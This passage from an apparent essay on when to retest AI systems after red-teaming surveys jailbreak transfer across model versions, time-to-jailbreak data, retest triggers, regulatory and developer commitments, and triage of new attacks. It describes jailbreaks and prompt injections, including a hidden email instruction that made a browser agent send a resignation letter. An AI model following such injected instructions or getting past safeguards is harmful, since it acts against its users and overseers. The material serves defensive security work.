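Opus 4.8 is a better test of whether the definitions can explain the difference, because Franco found real weaknesses in it in a domain that FAR.AI covered. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of the cyber requests and repeated rewriting on 18.5%. Even the higher figure, from attacks tailored to each request, is far below the success rate FAR.AI requires of a single jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 at its second-highest reasoning level, and note that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

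Finally, the two teams may not have attacked the same system. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had restored it with a new classifier. If Franco's first round came earlier, it tested the older safeguards.

### Old jailbreaks on new models

In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reported that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 also worked, unchanged, on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The jailbreak worked on every harmful request in FAR.AI's test, in subjects from biological weapons to terrorism, and took about 15 minutes of effort. FAR.AI had expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to fail, since developers patch the ones that circulate widely, and it adapted those in its pool for that reason. The DeepSeek result shows that this expectation was wrong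 for at least one developer.

V4-Pro had refused every one of these requests when the team asked plainly, so it would have scored perfectly on a test without attacks. Two other attacks, one prepared in 45 minutes and the other in two and a half hours, each worked 99.6% of the time. The model had little resistance to any of the three attacks, so the old jailbreak probably didn't depend on a rare flaw that DeepSeek had overlooked.

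This is the most extreme form of forward transfer. Finding it required no new method, since a regression test with publicly known jailbreaks would have caught it before release. A complete repair was impossible after release because DeepSeek cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried 11 published jailbreak methods on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. The attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was clearest within each family.

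But the newer models had an advantage in this test. When a method needed a model to develop its attacks on, Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini. They apparently did not adapt the attacks to each of the 12 targets, so the newest models mostly faced attacks tuned to older ones. Gemma 4 also did well against attacks developed on other models, but attacks succeeded about twice as often when the search adapted to it. Huang and colleagues' trend is good evidence that developers have learned to defend against older attacks, but it doesn't show that the newest models would do as well against attacks tuned to them.

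Greater capability can complicate the trend by making models easier to attack. Huang and colleagues found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often against small models than large ones because the small models couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and gave incoherent or irrelevant replies. A newer, more capable model may lose that accidental protection, so attacks could succeed more often even if its developer had not weakened its safety training.

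Huang and colleagues also show how changing the judge could produce a false trend. They labelled 330 replies by hand and used them to compare judging methods, including StrongREJECT, a published method that scores replies with a language model. StrongREJECT detected about a quarter of the real successes when it used GPT-4o-mini, but none when it used the much stronger GPT-5.1, because GPT-5.1 applied the method's strict criteria more strictly. A company that upgraded its judge along with its chatbot could therefore see its measured attack success rate fall to zero even if the chatbot was no more resistant to attack.

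### The time it takes to find a jailbreak

Success rates can be a poor guide when skilled testers always succeed eventually. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on tests going back to November 2023, says that the Institute's red-teamers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For a team with that record, the time taken to find a jailbreak is more informative than the success rate.

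Some safeguards now take much longer to break. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart, and its experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse on the later one. Computer Weekly reported that the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

The figure of 40 is probably much less precise than it sounds, because the time needed to find a jailbreak depends heavily on luck. If each of the two times came from a single search, and success was equally likely at every moment, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio would run from barely above 1 to more than 1,500. But the times rose over several generations, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole increase. UK AISI also limits the claim to certain models and certain kinds of harmful request, so the figure does not necessarily apply to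 a developer's whole range of models.

The gains seem to come from sustained work on safeguards, not automatically from a new version. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work with leading developers, Davies credits dedicated engineering with making attacks much harder. Timm and colleagues link the strongest results on their leaderboard to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. They note that Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI deployed multiple layers of defence with ChatGPT Agent that July. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were newer than those systems but were easy to break.

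These times also depend on the method. UK AISI's automated attack on the Constitutional Classifiers took months to develop, but an attacker who obtained a working copy would not need that development time.

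## The argument for retesting and the objections to it

Retesting uses money and skilled people that a company could put into other security work, and a weakness that nobody would ever exploit is hardly worth finding. The argument for retesting therefore needs more than a good chance that a new method will succeed. It has five premises:

1. The system, or a copy of it, is still in use.
2. Attackers will obtain the new method or an equivalent.
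3. The earlier test result does not limit what the new method can do.
4. Finding the weakness first lets someone reduce the harm.
5. The retest is a better use of effort than the alternatives.

A retest loses most of its value if any one of these fails badly. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new method would expose a serious weakness in its chatbot, and a 40% chance that fraudsters would exploit that weakness before the company learned of it some other way. The fake claims would cost $1 million, and a prompt repair would prevent half of the loss. A retest is then worth an average of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $60,000, which justifies a cost of $20,000. If the repair would prevent only a tenth of the loss, the value falls to $12,000, and the retest costs more than it is worth. A real company would have to estimate all these numbers, and most objections to retesting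 are reasons to make the estimates lower.

### Old systems and old parts

Once a developer retires a hosted model, its weaknesses can't do any harm. Retesting a snapshot of the model might still help researchers understand why the first test missed something, but it wouldn't protect anyone.

A model with only a few users left is harder to exclude from retesting. Fewer users means fewer potential victims of prompt injection, but a jailbreak needs only one user, the attacker, who can choose the least closely monitored model still available.

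Parts of an old system can also remain in later versions. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, released over seven and a half years. In the last version, 61% of the lines of code had not changed since the first. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported during the study, 62% were already in the first version.

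AI products probably inherit less than this, since a new model can replace all of the old one's parameters at once. But a company that changes its model may keep the same filter in front of it, and a method that got past the filter last year may still work.

### Whether attackers will get the method

Some attack methods require skill or access that few attackers have. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that real attackers tend to use simple methods, such as writing careful prompts, instead of calculating gradients. The insurer would therefore learn little of practical use from an attack that needs the model's parameters. A new way of steering a conversation is a much better candidate for a retest, because any customer could copy it.

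A method can also be hard to invent but easy to copy, like the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers. For such methods, the premise depends less on most attackers' skill than on how soon someone shares a working copy.

Defenders sometimes get a new method before attackers do. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) reports that the Firefox team scanned its browser for vulnerabilities with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs as a result. The team then scanned Firefox with an early version of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 vulnerabilities. The two counts may not be fully comparable, because Mozilla described the findings differently and may have put more work into the second scan.

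The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic had restricted the newer model to a handful of organisations. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen. That supports the premise, because attackers could find the same bugs by hiring such a researcher or waiting for a comparable model. Mozilla had a head start, which it would have lost by delaying the scan.

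### Results that do set a limit

An ordinary test gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so it can't rule out a better attack, but a mathematical proof sometimes can. Researchers have developed certified defences, mainly for image classifiers, which guarantee that no attack from a defined family will work. In randomised smoothing, a common technique, the classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, then, with high probability, no change to the picture below a certain size can alter that result. The guarantee holds however the attacker searches for the change, so retesting with new ways of finding such small changes would be pointless.

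Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that such guarantees are narrower than they sound. A guarantee about small changes to pixels is unlikely to cover an attacker who rotates the picture. It also covers only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is right. If the attacker altered the picture before the classifier first saw it, the wrong label can receive a certificate. Cullen and colleagues argue that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security", especially if a company concludes from them that it needs no other protection.

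It is hard even to define a small change to a conversation with a chatbot. The premise that an earlier result does not limit what a new method can find therefore holds for almost any chatbot a company might want to retest.

### Whether finding flaws leaves fewer to find

Fixing a weakness helps most if attackers would otherwise have used it. If a system has a practically endless supply of weaknesses, attackers can just find another. Software researchers debated this two decades ago, and their disagreement bears on whether retesting ever makes a system safer.

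In the 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla used a US government index of known software vulnerabilities to work out how old each one was when it became public. If finding vulnerabilities leaves fewer to find, reports about a release should become rarer as it ages. Rescorla fitted trends to four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no statistically significant decline in any of them. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year programmers introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

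Pooling all 1,391 vulnerabilities produced a downward curve, with a half-life of about 2.8 years. But Rescorla warned that the pooled data exaggerated the decline, partly because recent programs could not yet have any old vulnerabilities. He could not rule out that the supply of vulnerabilities was hardly shrinking.

He then asked whether someone who finds a vulnerability should disclose it. Let C_pub be the damage attackers do once it is public, before everyone has installed the fix. Let C_priv be the extra damage criminals do in secret if they find it first, and p the probability that they will. Disclosure costs C_pub for certain, while silence costs p(C_priv + C_pub) on average. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

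p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only if p, the probability that criminals will find the vulnerability, is above 91%. Rescorla argued that even if criminals were certain to find it eventually, later damage is better than damage now. Using the pooled curve and discounting future costs at 3% a year, discovery by criminals would have to cost about 12% more than disclosure for disclosure to be worthwhile. He suggested moving some of the effort from finding vulnerabilities to recovering from attacks.

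Ozment and Schechter checked the claim about supply with better data. The index often omitted older versions that had the same vulnerability, which made vulnerabilities look younger than they were, so they instead dated each one by reading OpenBSD's source code. Reports of vulnerabilities present from the start fell from 58 in the first half of the study period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two-thirds of these vulnerabilities.

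The decline was slow, since half of those vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be found. In a note added to an earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment acknowledges that the supply shrank more slowly than he had first estimated. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both had become more secure with time, although newly written code was not necessarily better.

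The OpenBSD evidence is more convincing than Rescorla's because its dates are more accurate, but it comes from an unusually careful project. Both studies counted vulnerability reports without measuring how hard people were looking. If researchers lost interest in an old release, reports about it would fall even if it had as many vulnerabilities as before. Neither study measured how many break-ins the repairs prevented.

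Rescorla's argument is less damaging to retesting than his title suggests. He limited it mainly to new examples of known kinds of vulnerability, and said that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. His doubts therefore apply more to repeating an old test than to trying a new method.

OpenBSD's falling numbers are not a good argument against new methods either. When someone found several closely related vulnerabilities within a few days, Ozment and Schechter counted them as one to keep their data points independent. One reason they gave for such clusters was that someone had discovered a new search technique. Their curve therefore smooths over the jump in discoveries that a new method can cause. Firefox had such a jump in 2026, several years after the period in which Shi and colleagues found it growing more secure.

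The tradeoff is also different for a hosted chatbot. In Rescorla's analysis, the damage after public disclosure (C_pub) is large because many people take months to install a fix, and attackers can learn about the flaw from the announcement. The insurer can repair its chatbot for every customer at once and need not publish the attack, so C_pub is close to zero. Fixing the weakness then makes sense even if criminals would probably never have found it. Rescorla noted that private repairs would change the tradeoff.

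Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, was more hopeful. The Next Web quotes him as saying that the browser's defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". The scan supports only the claim that defenders can find many more than before, since one model's findings are little evidence of what a different method would find. It is even less clear that anyone could find every jailbreak for a language model, which accepts almost any text as input.

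### Breaking, fixing and failing to fix

Drawing on their tests of more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team accept that the work is never finished. They argue that developers can't guarantee an AI system's safety, so they should make it as difficult to break as possible. They recommend repeating the break-fix cycle until the system resists a wide range of attacks. Because repairs can introduce new risks, they say that continual attack and defence "may be more effective" at making attacks harder than a single round of red teaming.

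That claim is modest and rests on professional experience. The team did not give one product a single round and a similar product several cheaper ones, then compare how hard each was to break. But the argument is easier to defend than a promise to find every flaw, because repairs can deter attackers even if some weaknesses remain. If an attack on the insurer's chatbot took ten minutes before a repair and takes three days afterwards, many fraudsters will give up.

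A repair can leave a system almost as easy to attack as before if it blocks only the attacks the team has already found. Cullen and colleagues describe most defences for machine-learning models as responses to particular attacks, which an attacker can defeat by finding one undefended route. In one example, developers trained classifiers to resist attacks that changed a picture in one step, and researchers responded with attacks that took several steps. The insurer could make the same mistake by training its chatbot to refuse the nine conversations that succeeded in June. To find out whether the repair made the chatbot harder for anyone else to attack, the team would have to run its June program again and let it adapt to the repaired chatbot.

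Some red-team findings never lead to a repair. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined 104 research papers and six public red-team exercises on models such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model, and it was often unclear whether the developer had dealt with the problem. Developers' public responses to research on jailbreaks were also muted. A rare exception involved an attack that extracted ChatGPT's training data. The researchers told OpenAI about the attack and published 90 days later, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT to resist it only after they had published.

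The paper warns that red teaming can become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites having run a test without disclosing the results or what it fixed. It argues that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on security theatre. A company's own red team may also be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and outsiders who might recommend it seldom have the power to block it.

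Six exercises are a small sample, and the researchers could see only what companies had made public. A company that decided to release a model may also have fixed its problems adequately. More recently, Amazon's findings about Claude Fable 5 did lead to its suspension and to a new classifier, although the government had to step in first.

The same paper found that in all six exercises, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so its criticism is mostly about what happens after a discovery. This matters for retesting because a company that did nothing about the findings of one test is unlikely to do more about those of the next. A retest can reduce harm only if someone has the authority, time and money to act on it, and an organisation without such a person should hire one before paying for another test.

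### Other uses of the same money

Majumdar and colleagues say red teaming is only a small part of the tools needed for AI security. A company with a fixed budget might do better to spend more on the first test, on monitoring, or on limiting the damage a compromised system can do, instead of on retesting.

A stronger first test finds weaknesses before any attacker can use them. Many retests that overturned earlier results used ideas the original testers could have tried, such as adapting the attack to the defence or holding a conversation. These retests support improving first tests more than scheduling second ones. If the insurer's January team could have tried whole conversations, the company gained nothing by waiting until June to try them.

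In the earlier toy model, one week of testing with a new method found more weaknesses than ten extra weeks with the old one. If the new method doesn't exist until June, a company can't use it in January, however large its budget. This applies especially to methods that rely on newer AI models, like Mozilla's second scan. Waiting also lets a company spend its money on products that people still use and methods that have worked elsewhere, though any weakness remains unfixed in the meantime.

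Monitoring can catch attackers who use unforeseen methods, because most attackers fail several times before they succeed. Suppose the insurer's monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting each harmful attempt, independently of the others. Nasr and colleagues' search attack typically took between 13 and 110 queries to succeed. The monitoring would detect at least one of 13 attempts about 49% of the time, and at least one of 110 more than 99% of the time. If the insurer blocked the account after the first alert, it would stop many attacks without knowing how they worked.

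But an attacker with a finished jailbreak may need only one message, and would escape notice 95% of the time. Others could spread their attempts over several accounts, or disguise them in a way the monitoring fails to recognise. In a prompt injection, the account belongs to the victim, so blocking it punishes the wrong person. Monitoring is part of the system, so a company that relies on it has to include it in retests.

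Limiting what an AI agent can do is the most reliable of these options for the harms it covers. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted material may produce any output. An email assistant designed this way might be able to summarise messages but not send them or display links. A hidden instruction could still take over the model, but the model could not send the user's files to a stranger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also describe a video-processing product with a vulnerable software component. The remedy included isolating that component from the network.

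These limits keep working when attackers invent new methods, so for agents they should usually come before retesting. They also make the agent less useful, and someone still has to check that they work. They don't help when the text itself is harmful. The insurer can stop its chatbot from approving claims, but the chatbot has to talk to customers, so these limits can't stop it from explaining how to fake a claim.

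None of the studies described here compared how much harm these options prevent for the same money, so any ranking depends on reasoning and on the product. A sensible order for the insurer would be to remove powers the chatbot doesn't need, then include adaptive conversations in the first test, then monitor accounts. After that, a retest is probably a better use of money than more of the first test, provided the insurer's customers could use the new method.

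### An old open-weight model that breaks completely

Suppose a developer released an open-weight model in 2024 after it had refused all 200 harmful requests in a test. In 2026, a red team tries a new method and gets a harmful answer to every one of them. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't alter or recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

A new jailbreak may change little for a skilled attacker with a private copy of the model, because someone who controls the model's parameters doesn't need a clever prompt to get around its safety training. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* describes an attack that gets toxic text from a safety-trained model by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. The new jailbreak mainly helps people who lack that skill or who can reach the model only through a company's service.

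The companies that run those services can put a filter in front of the model, monitor accounts, or move their customers to a different model. The insurer could do the same if its chatbot ran on this model. The finding is especially valuable to these companies if the new method is a prompt injection, because the attacker is an outsider with no control over the model and the company running it has good reason to protect its users.

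Websites that distribute the model can attach a warning and offer the safer version by default, which protects some future users. The developer can try the method on its next model before release, while it can still fix the model. This check would have helped DeepSeek. Organisations that defend against the harm may also benefit. For example, banks can prepare for more phishing emails if the old model will now write convincing ones for anyone who asks.

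Publishing a working attack on an open-weight model could make Rescorla's public damage large and long-lasting, because many copies will never receive a fix. That is a strong reason to give the attack privately to the developer and the largest hosting companies. However, nobody has a complete list of who runs the model, so a private warning will miss many of the businesses that need it. The red team can reach them by publishing the model's name, the kind of attack and the success rate, but not the prompts. If the prompts are already circulating, keeping quiet protects hardly anyone.

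One retest could serve every company that runs the model, so each has an incentive to wait for another to pay for it. It therefore makes more sense for the developer or a public body to fund the retest, even though neither can fix the copies already in use.

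## When to retest

A retesting programme can set triggers, which are dates, changes or events chosen in advance to start a new test. Without them, the red team has to weigh each retest against its other work that month, and it is easy to put off retesting a system that has caused no trouble lately.

### Dates, changes and news

A calendar trigger starts a test on fixed dates, such as the first Monday of January and July. The test happens even if nobody has noticed a reason for it, so it may catch an update the supplier never announced, a filter rule that somebody edited and forgot, or an attack method that the team overlooked when it came out. However, a method that appears in mid-January won't be tried until July. A date also guarantees only that some test takes place, so the rule has to require new attacks as well. Otherwise, the insurer's team could send the same 400 messages every six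 months and keep to its schedule for years without ever trying a whole conversation.

With a change trigger, the company retests whenever it alters the system or puts it to a new use. This is a natural way to catch weaknesses introduced by updates, which sometimes make a model easier to break. A new use can matter as much as new code. If the insurer lets its chatbot approve claims under $500, a jailbreak that used to produce bad advice can now produce a payout, even if the model and filters are the same. But a company that rents its model may never hear about the supplier's changes. And if only system changes trigger tests, the company will never test an unchanged system against new attack methods.

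A news trigger starts a test when something relevant happens elsewhere, such as researchers publishing a method, a competitor suffering an attack, or a stranger reporting a jailbreak. It is the only one of the three triggers that responds to a new method itself. However, it depends on somebody following the news, and it can't help with methods that attackers keep secret. It will also raise false alarms, because many published attacks don't apply to a given company's products.

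A programme that can afford it should use all three, with the calendar as the backstop for whatever the other two miss.

### How long a new method waits

If a team tests at regular intervals and a new method appears at a random time between two tests, the average wait before testing it is half the interval. With tests every six months, that is 13 weeks. If the team instead responds to news of new methods and needs two weeks of triage (quick checks to decide whether a method deserves a full test), the wait is two weeks regardless of when the method appears.

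| Rule | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Test once a year | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Test every half-year | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Test every quarter | 6.5 weeks | 13 weeks |
| News trigger, for methods the team notices | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Half-yearly tests, plus a news trigger that notices 70% of methods | 5.3 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Test only after changes, on a system that never changes | No limit | No limit |

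To bring the average down to two weeks through scheduled tests alone, the team would have to test every four weeks, or 13 times a year instead of twice.

The combined rule is the most realistic of these. Under it, 70% of methods wait two weeks and the 30% that the team overlooks wait 13, so the overlooked methods account for 3.9 weeks of the 5.3-week average. Noticing 90% of methods would cut the average to 3.1 weeks. Halving the triage time would cut it only to 4.6, so improving the team's reading would help more than speeding up triage.

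The T/2 formula applies only when tests are evenly spaced. When tests follow system changes, the gaps between them vary, and a new method is more likely to appear during a long gap than a short one. If updates come completely at random, 26 weeks apart on average, the average wait for the next test is 26 weeks, not 13. Postponing scheduled tests when the team is busy causes a milder version of the same problem.

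Attackers can also exploit the system during the test and repair that follow the wait. If a full test takes four weeks and a repair takes two, the insurer's chatbot stays vulnerable for an average of 19 weeks under half-yearly tests and eight under the news trigger. The news trigger therefore cuts the vulnerable time by 58%, which is still large but well below the 85% cut in the wait alone.

Financial rules allow much longer waits. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires selected financial firms to undergo a test modelled on current attackers at least every three years, with yearly tests of the systems behind their critical functions. By the T/2 formula, a new method would wait an average of six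 months for the card industry's test and 18 months for the EU's three-yearly test. Firms can accept these waits partly because they install fixes for common software as suppliers release them, without waiting for the next test. The insurer receives no such fixes for the instructions and filters it wrote itself.

Very short intervals can make the tests worse. In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a round of evaluations in 2024 that finished three days after a three-month deadline. The company said the extra days had produced better evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Those evaluations measured the models' capabilities rather than the strength of their safeguards, but a red team with a deadline faces the same temptation to reuse existing methods. The longer interval also doubles the average wait, from 6.5 weeks to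 13.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can meet these duties by following a code of practice, and Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these duties. The chapter covers models rather than the products built on them, so it could bind the insurer's supplier but not the insurer. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026.

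Measure 1.2 of the Code has providers assess their models continuously, with light checks most of the time and a full assessment on certain occasions. The light checks may be automated, and each provider chooses and justifies the trigger points for them. The Code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power a model uses when it runs, or its "affordances", which include the tools it can reach. Apart from time, these all concern the model or its use, and none is an outside development such as a new red-team method. The list is illustrative, though, so a provider could add one.

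Providers must also monitor a model after its release. Suggested methods include bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws), public leaderboards, and watching forums and social media. A provider that did all this would probably hear about an important new jailbreak quickly. Depending on what it learns, the provider must broaden or deepen its assessment, or carry out a full one.

Before releasing a model, every provider must do a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the provider must add safeguards and assess the risks again. Measure 7.6, which covers updates to the report each provider files on its model, sets out when the provider must repeat the full assessment.

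Under one of the conditions, a provider must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. The exemption for unchanged models makes the six-month deadline much less useful for retesting, because a model can qualify just when a new method has made its old test result out of date. For these models, the rule works more like a requirement to update the report when the model changes.

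The other condition applies whenever a provider has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for calling the risks acceptable. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions under which the provider said its case would fail has come about.
2. The model has changed materially.
3. People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
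4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New developments cast doubt on the earlier evaluations, or "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods".

A new attack method could fall under the fifth example, because red teaming is a form of model evaluation under the Code, but its publication alone would not oblige a provider to retest. The examples illustrate the general test, which is whether the provider's own case still holds. A new jailbreak does not weaken a provider's argument that its model lacks the biology knowledge to help anyone make a weapon. But if the provider argues that its filters block such requests, and the method has just bypassed similar filters at another company, the provider would struggle to claim that it had no grounds to look again.

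Many cases will fall between these two. A provider that has not tried the method may have no particular reason to think it works on its model, and so no clear duty to try it. The Code does not expressly require a quick trial of each new method.

The standards in Appendix 3 apply only once a full assessment has begun, so they don't determine when the next one starts. During an assessment, the provider must use state-of-the-art techniques and match the skill of the attackers it is worried about. It must test its safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking and consider whether anyone has already got around them. The more its case depends on the safeguards, the more thorough this testing must be. An assessment that ignored a well-known new method would probably fall short of these standards.

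A provider could use the first example to close the gap itself. It could state that its case would fail if someone published a method that bypasses filters like its own. Each such publication would then be a ground for reassessment. If a provider relies on filters but leaves this condition out, a regulator reading the report could reasonably ask why.

One of the Code's recitals, which explain the principles behind its rules, says that providers need not duplicate assessments that are "still appropriate" to the risks. This is a weak argument for leaving an old red-team result alone, because a test with a new method does not duplicate a test without it. The recital is more useful for limiting the cost of a retest. If the model has not changed, the provider can keep its old measurements of the model's knowledge and redo only the safeguard tests.

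Under the Code, a provider that deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for a new assessment must finish the assessment before releasing the changed version. If outside news prompts the assessment, the provider only has to finish it "within a reasonable amount of time". The appendix suggests that evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days, so even a prompt response could take more than a month.

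### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model the company offers to the public, whether or not the model has changed, so this schedule has no exemption like the Code's. The report must describe the safeguards and discuss how effective they are, but the policy does not require anyone to attack them again for each report.

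Between reports, Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both triggers depend on the company's own model development, so a new jailbreak would not activate either. The policy comes closest to a trigger based on outside developments in its plans for guarding against chemical and biological weapons, which include red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence for "continually assessing the threat of jailbreaks". These plans set no interval or response time.

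In the same plans, the company promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. But a new filter could meet that standard and still fail against an automated attack like the UK AI Security Institute's.

An earlier plan came closer to retesting in response to news of an attack. In October 2024, Anthropic described a "rapid response" plan for new jailbreaks, which it called non-binding. If its monitoring or bug bounty turned up a new jailbreak, the company would patch the hole, then retrain its filters and test them against the new pattern. Anthropic responded similarly to Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, restoring the model with a new classifier 19 days after suspending it.

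OpenAI's commitments also refer mainly to dates and changes. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company reconsiders at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. Blockport's summary is brief and may omit other conditions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company evaluates models and safeguards at each stage from research to public release, and that a model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

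Companies have a fair reason to be vague about when they will retest after a new attack. If a developer promised a full retest within two weeks of every published jailbreak, anyone could trigger one by posting a jailbreak on social media. But a developer could promise to triage each credible report within two weeks, and to retest in full when the triage finds a problem. This would take much less work, and outsiders could check whether the developer had kept its promise.

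### Testing that never stops

A developer can also run an automated attacker continuously. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one built to test the agent in the company's Atlas web browser. The agent reads pages and emails and can click and type as the user would, so an instruction hidden in a page or email could do serious damage.

The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. Before committing to an attack, it can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary. An outsider would see much less, because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI hopes this advantage will let its own attacker find weaknesses first.

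In one demonstration, an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions hidden in it and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-team campaign or in outside reports. One new class of attack led OpenAI to release an update with a retrained model and stronger surrounding safeguards. This is good evidence that a new method can add to what human testers find. It is weaker evidence that the human testers missed something, because OpenAI does not say whether the agent stayed the same between the two tests. OpenAI also does not give success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

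Continuous testing almost eliminates the wait for methods that the automated attacker can discover, but it helps much less with other methods. Like method A in the toy model, the attacker may have a blind spot that remains even if it runs every night. OpenAI partly addresses this by giving the attacker techniques observed in real attacks, which amounts to a news trigger. The attacker should also improve as OpenAI trains it from stronger models. OpenAI tests its own research systems similarly, by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the closed environments where it trains models.

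Few companies could copy the Atlas programme. The insurer can't see its supplier's hidden reasoning or afford to train an attacker of its own. It could run regression tests every night at little cost, in case its supplier updates the model without notice. It would still need people to find and try new methods.

### Triage for a newly published method

A small programme can't run a full test every time somebody publishes an attack, so its team can first check whether the attackers in its threat model could use the method. If they could, the team can go through three steps, each requiring more resources than the last.

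The team begins by reproducing the method on a system where it is known to work, ideally an open-weight model, because nobody can have patched it since. If the method fails there, the team has probably made a mistake, or the published claim is wrong. Either way, the method's failure on the company's own systems would not show that they can resist it.

The team next runs a screen, a small test on the company's most exposed systems. A system's exposure depends on whether an attacker can get material to it and what it could then do. The team should let the method adapt to each system, because copying the published examples may badly understate the danger, as the older attacks did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

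The last step is a full retest of each system on which the screen succeeded.

Suppose the insurer now has six AI systems and 40 expert-days to test them against a new method of prompt injection through documents. Reproducing the method takes three days, each screen of 30 attempts takes two, and each full retest takes 12. The team screens the systems in order from most to least exposed.

| System | What it reads and can do | Successes in 30 attempts |
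|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | Reads customers' documents and pays small claims | 6 |
| Email assistant | Reads outside email and can forward files | 0 |
| Coding assistant | Reads outside code and can edit the website | 0 |
| Claims chatbot | Reads uploaded files and answers questions | 2 |
| Document search | Reads files that staff have saved | 0 |
| Marketing tool | Reads only notes that staff have written | 0 |

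Reproducing the method and running six screens took 15 days. Full retests of the payment agent and the chatbot took another 24, for a total of 39. Without the screens, the insurer could have spent the same 39 days reproducing the method and fully retesting its three most exposed systems. It would have learned more about the email and coding assistants but missed the weakness in the chatbot. If the weak systems had all been among the three most exposed, the screens would have added very little.

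Two testers could finish the first 15 days of work in seven and a half working days, within the two weeks allowed for triage. Six successful attacks are reason enough for the insurer to start requiring human approval for the agent's payments that same day, without waiting for the full retest. The full retest can then measure the weakness and show whether a repair works.

An injection that never succeeded in 30 attempts may still work occasionally. If it really worked 10% of the time on the email assistant, 30 independent attempts would have only about a 4% chance of missing it. If it worked 2% of the time, that chance would be about 55%. For a system that can send money, a 2% success rate may be enough for a fraudster who files many claims, so the insurer should plan a larger screen for that system. With 150 attempts, the chance of missing a 2% rate falls to about 5%.

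A person should also read every reply in the screen, because the investigation of that system could end if an automated judge misses a successful attack at this stage. Reading 30 replies takes an hour or two.

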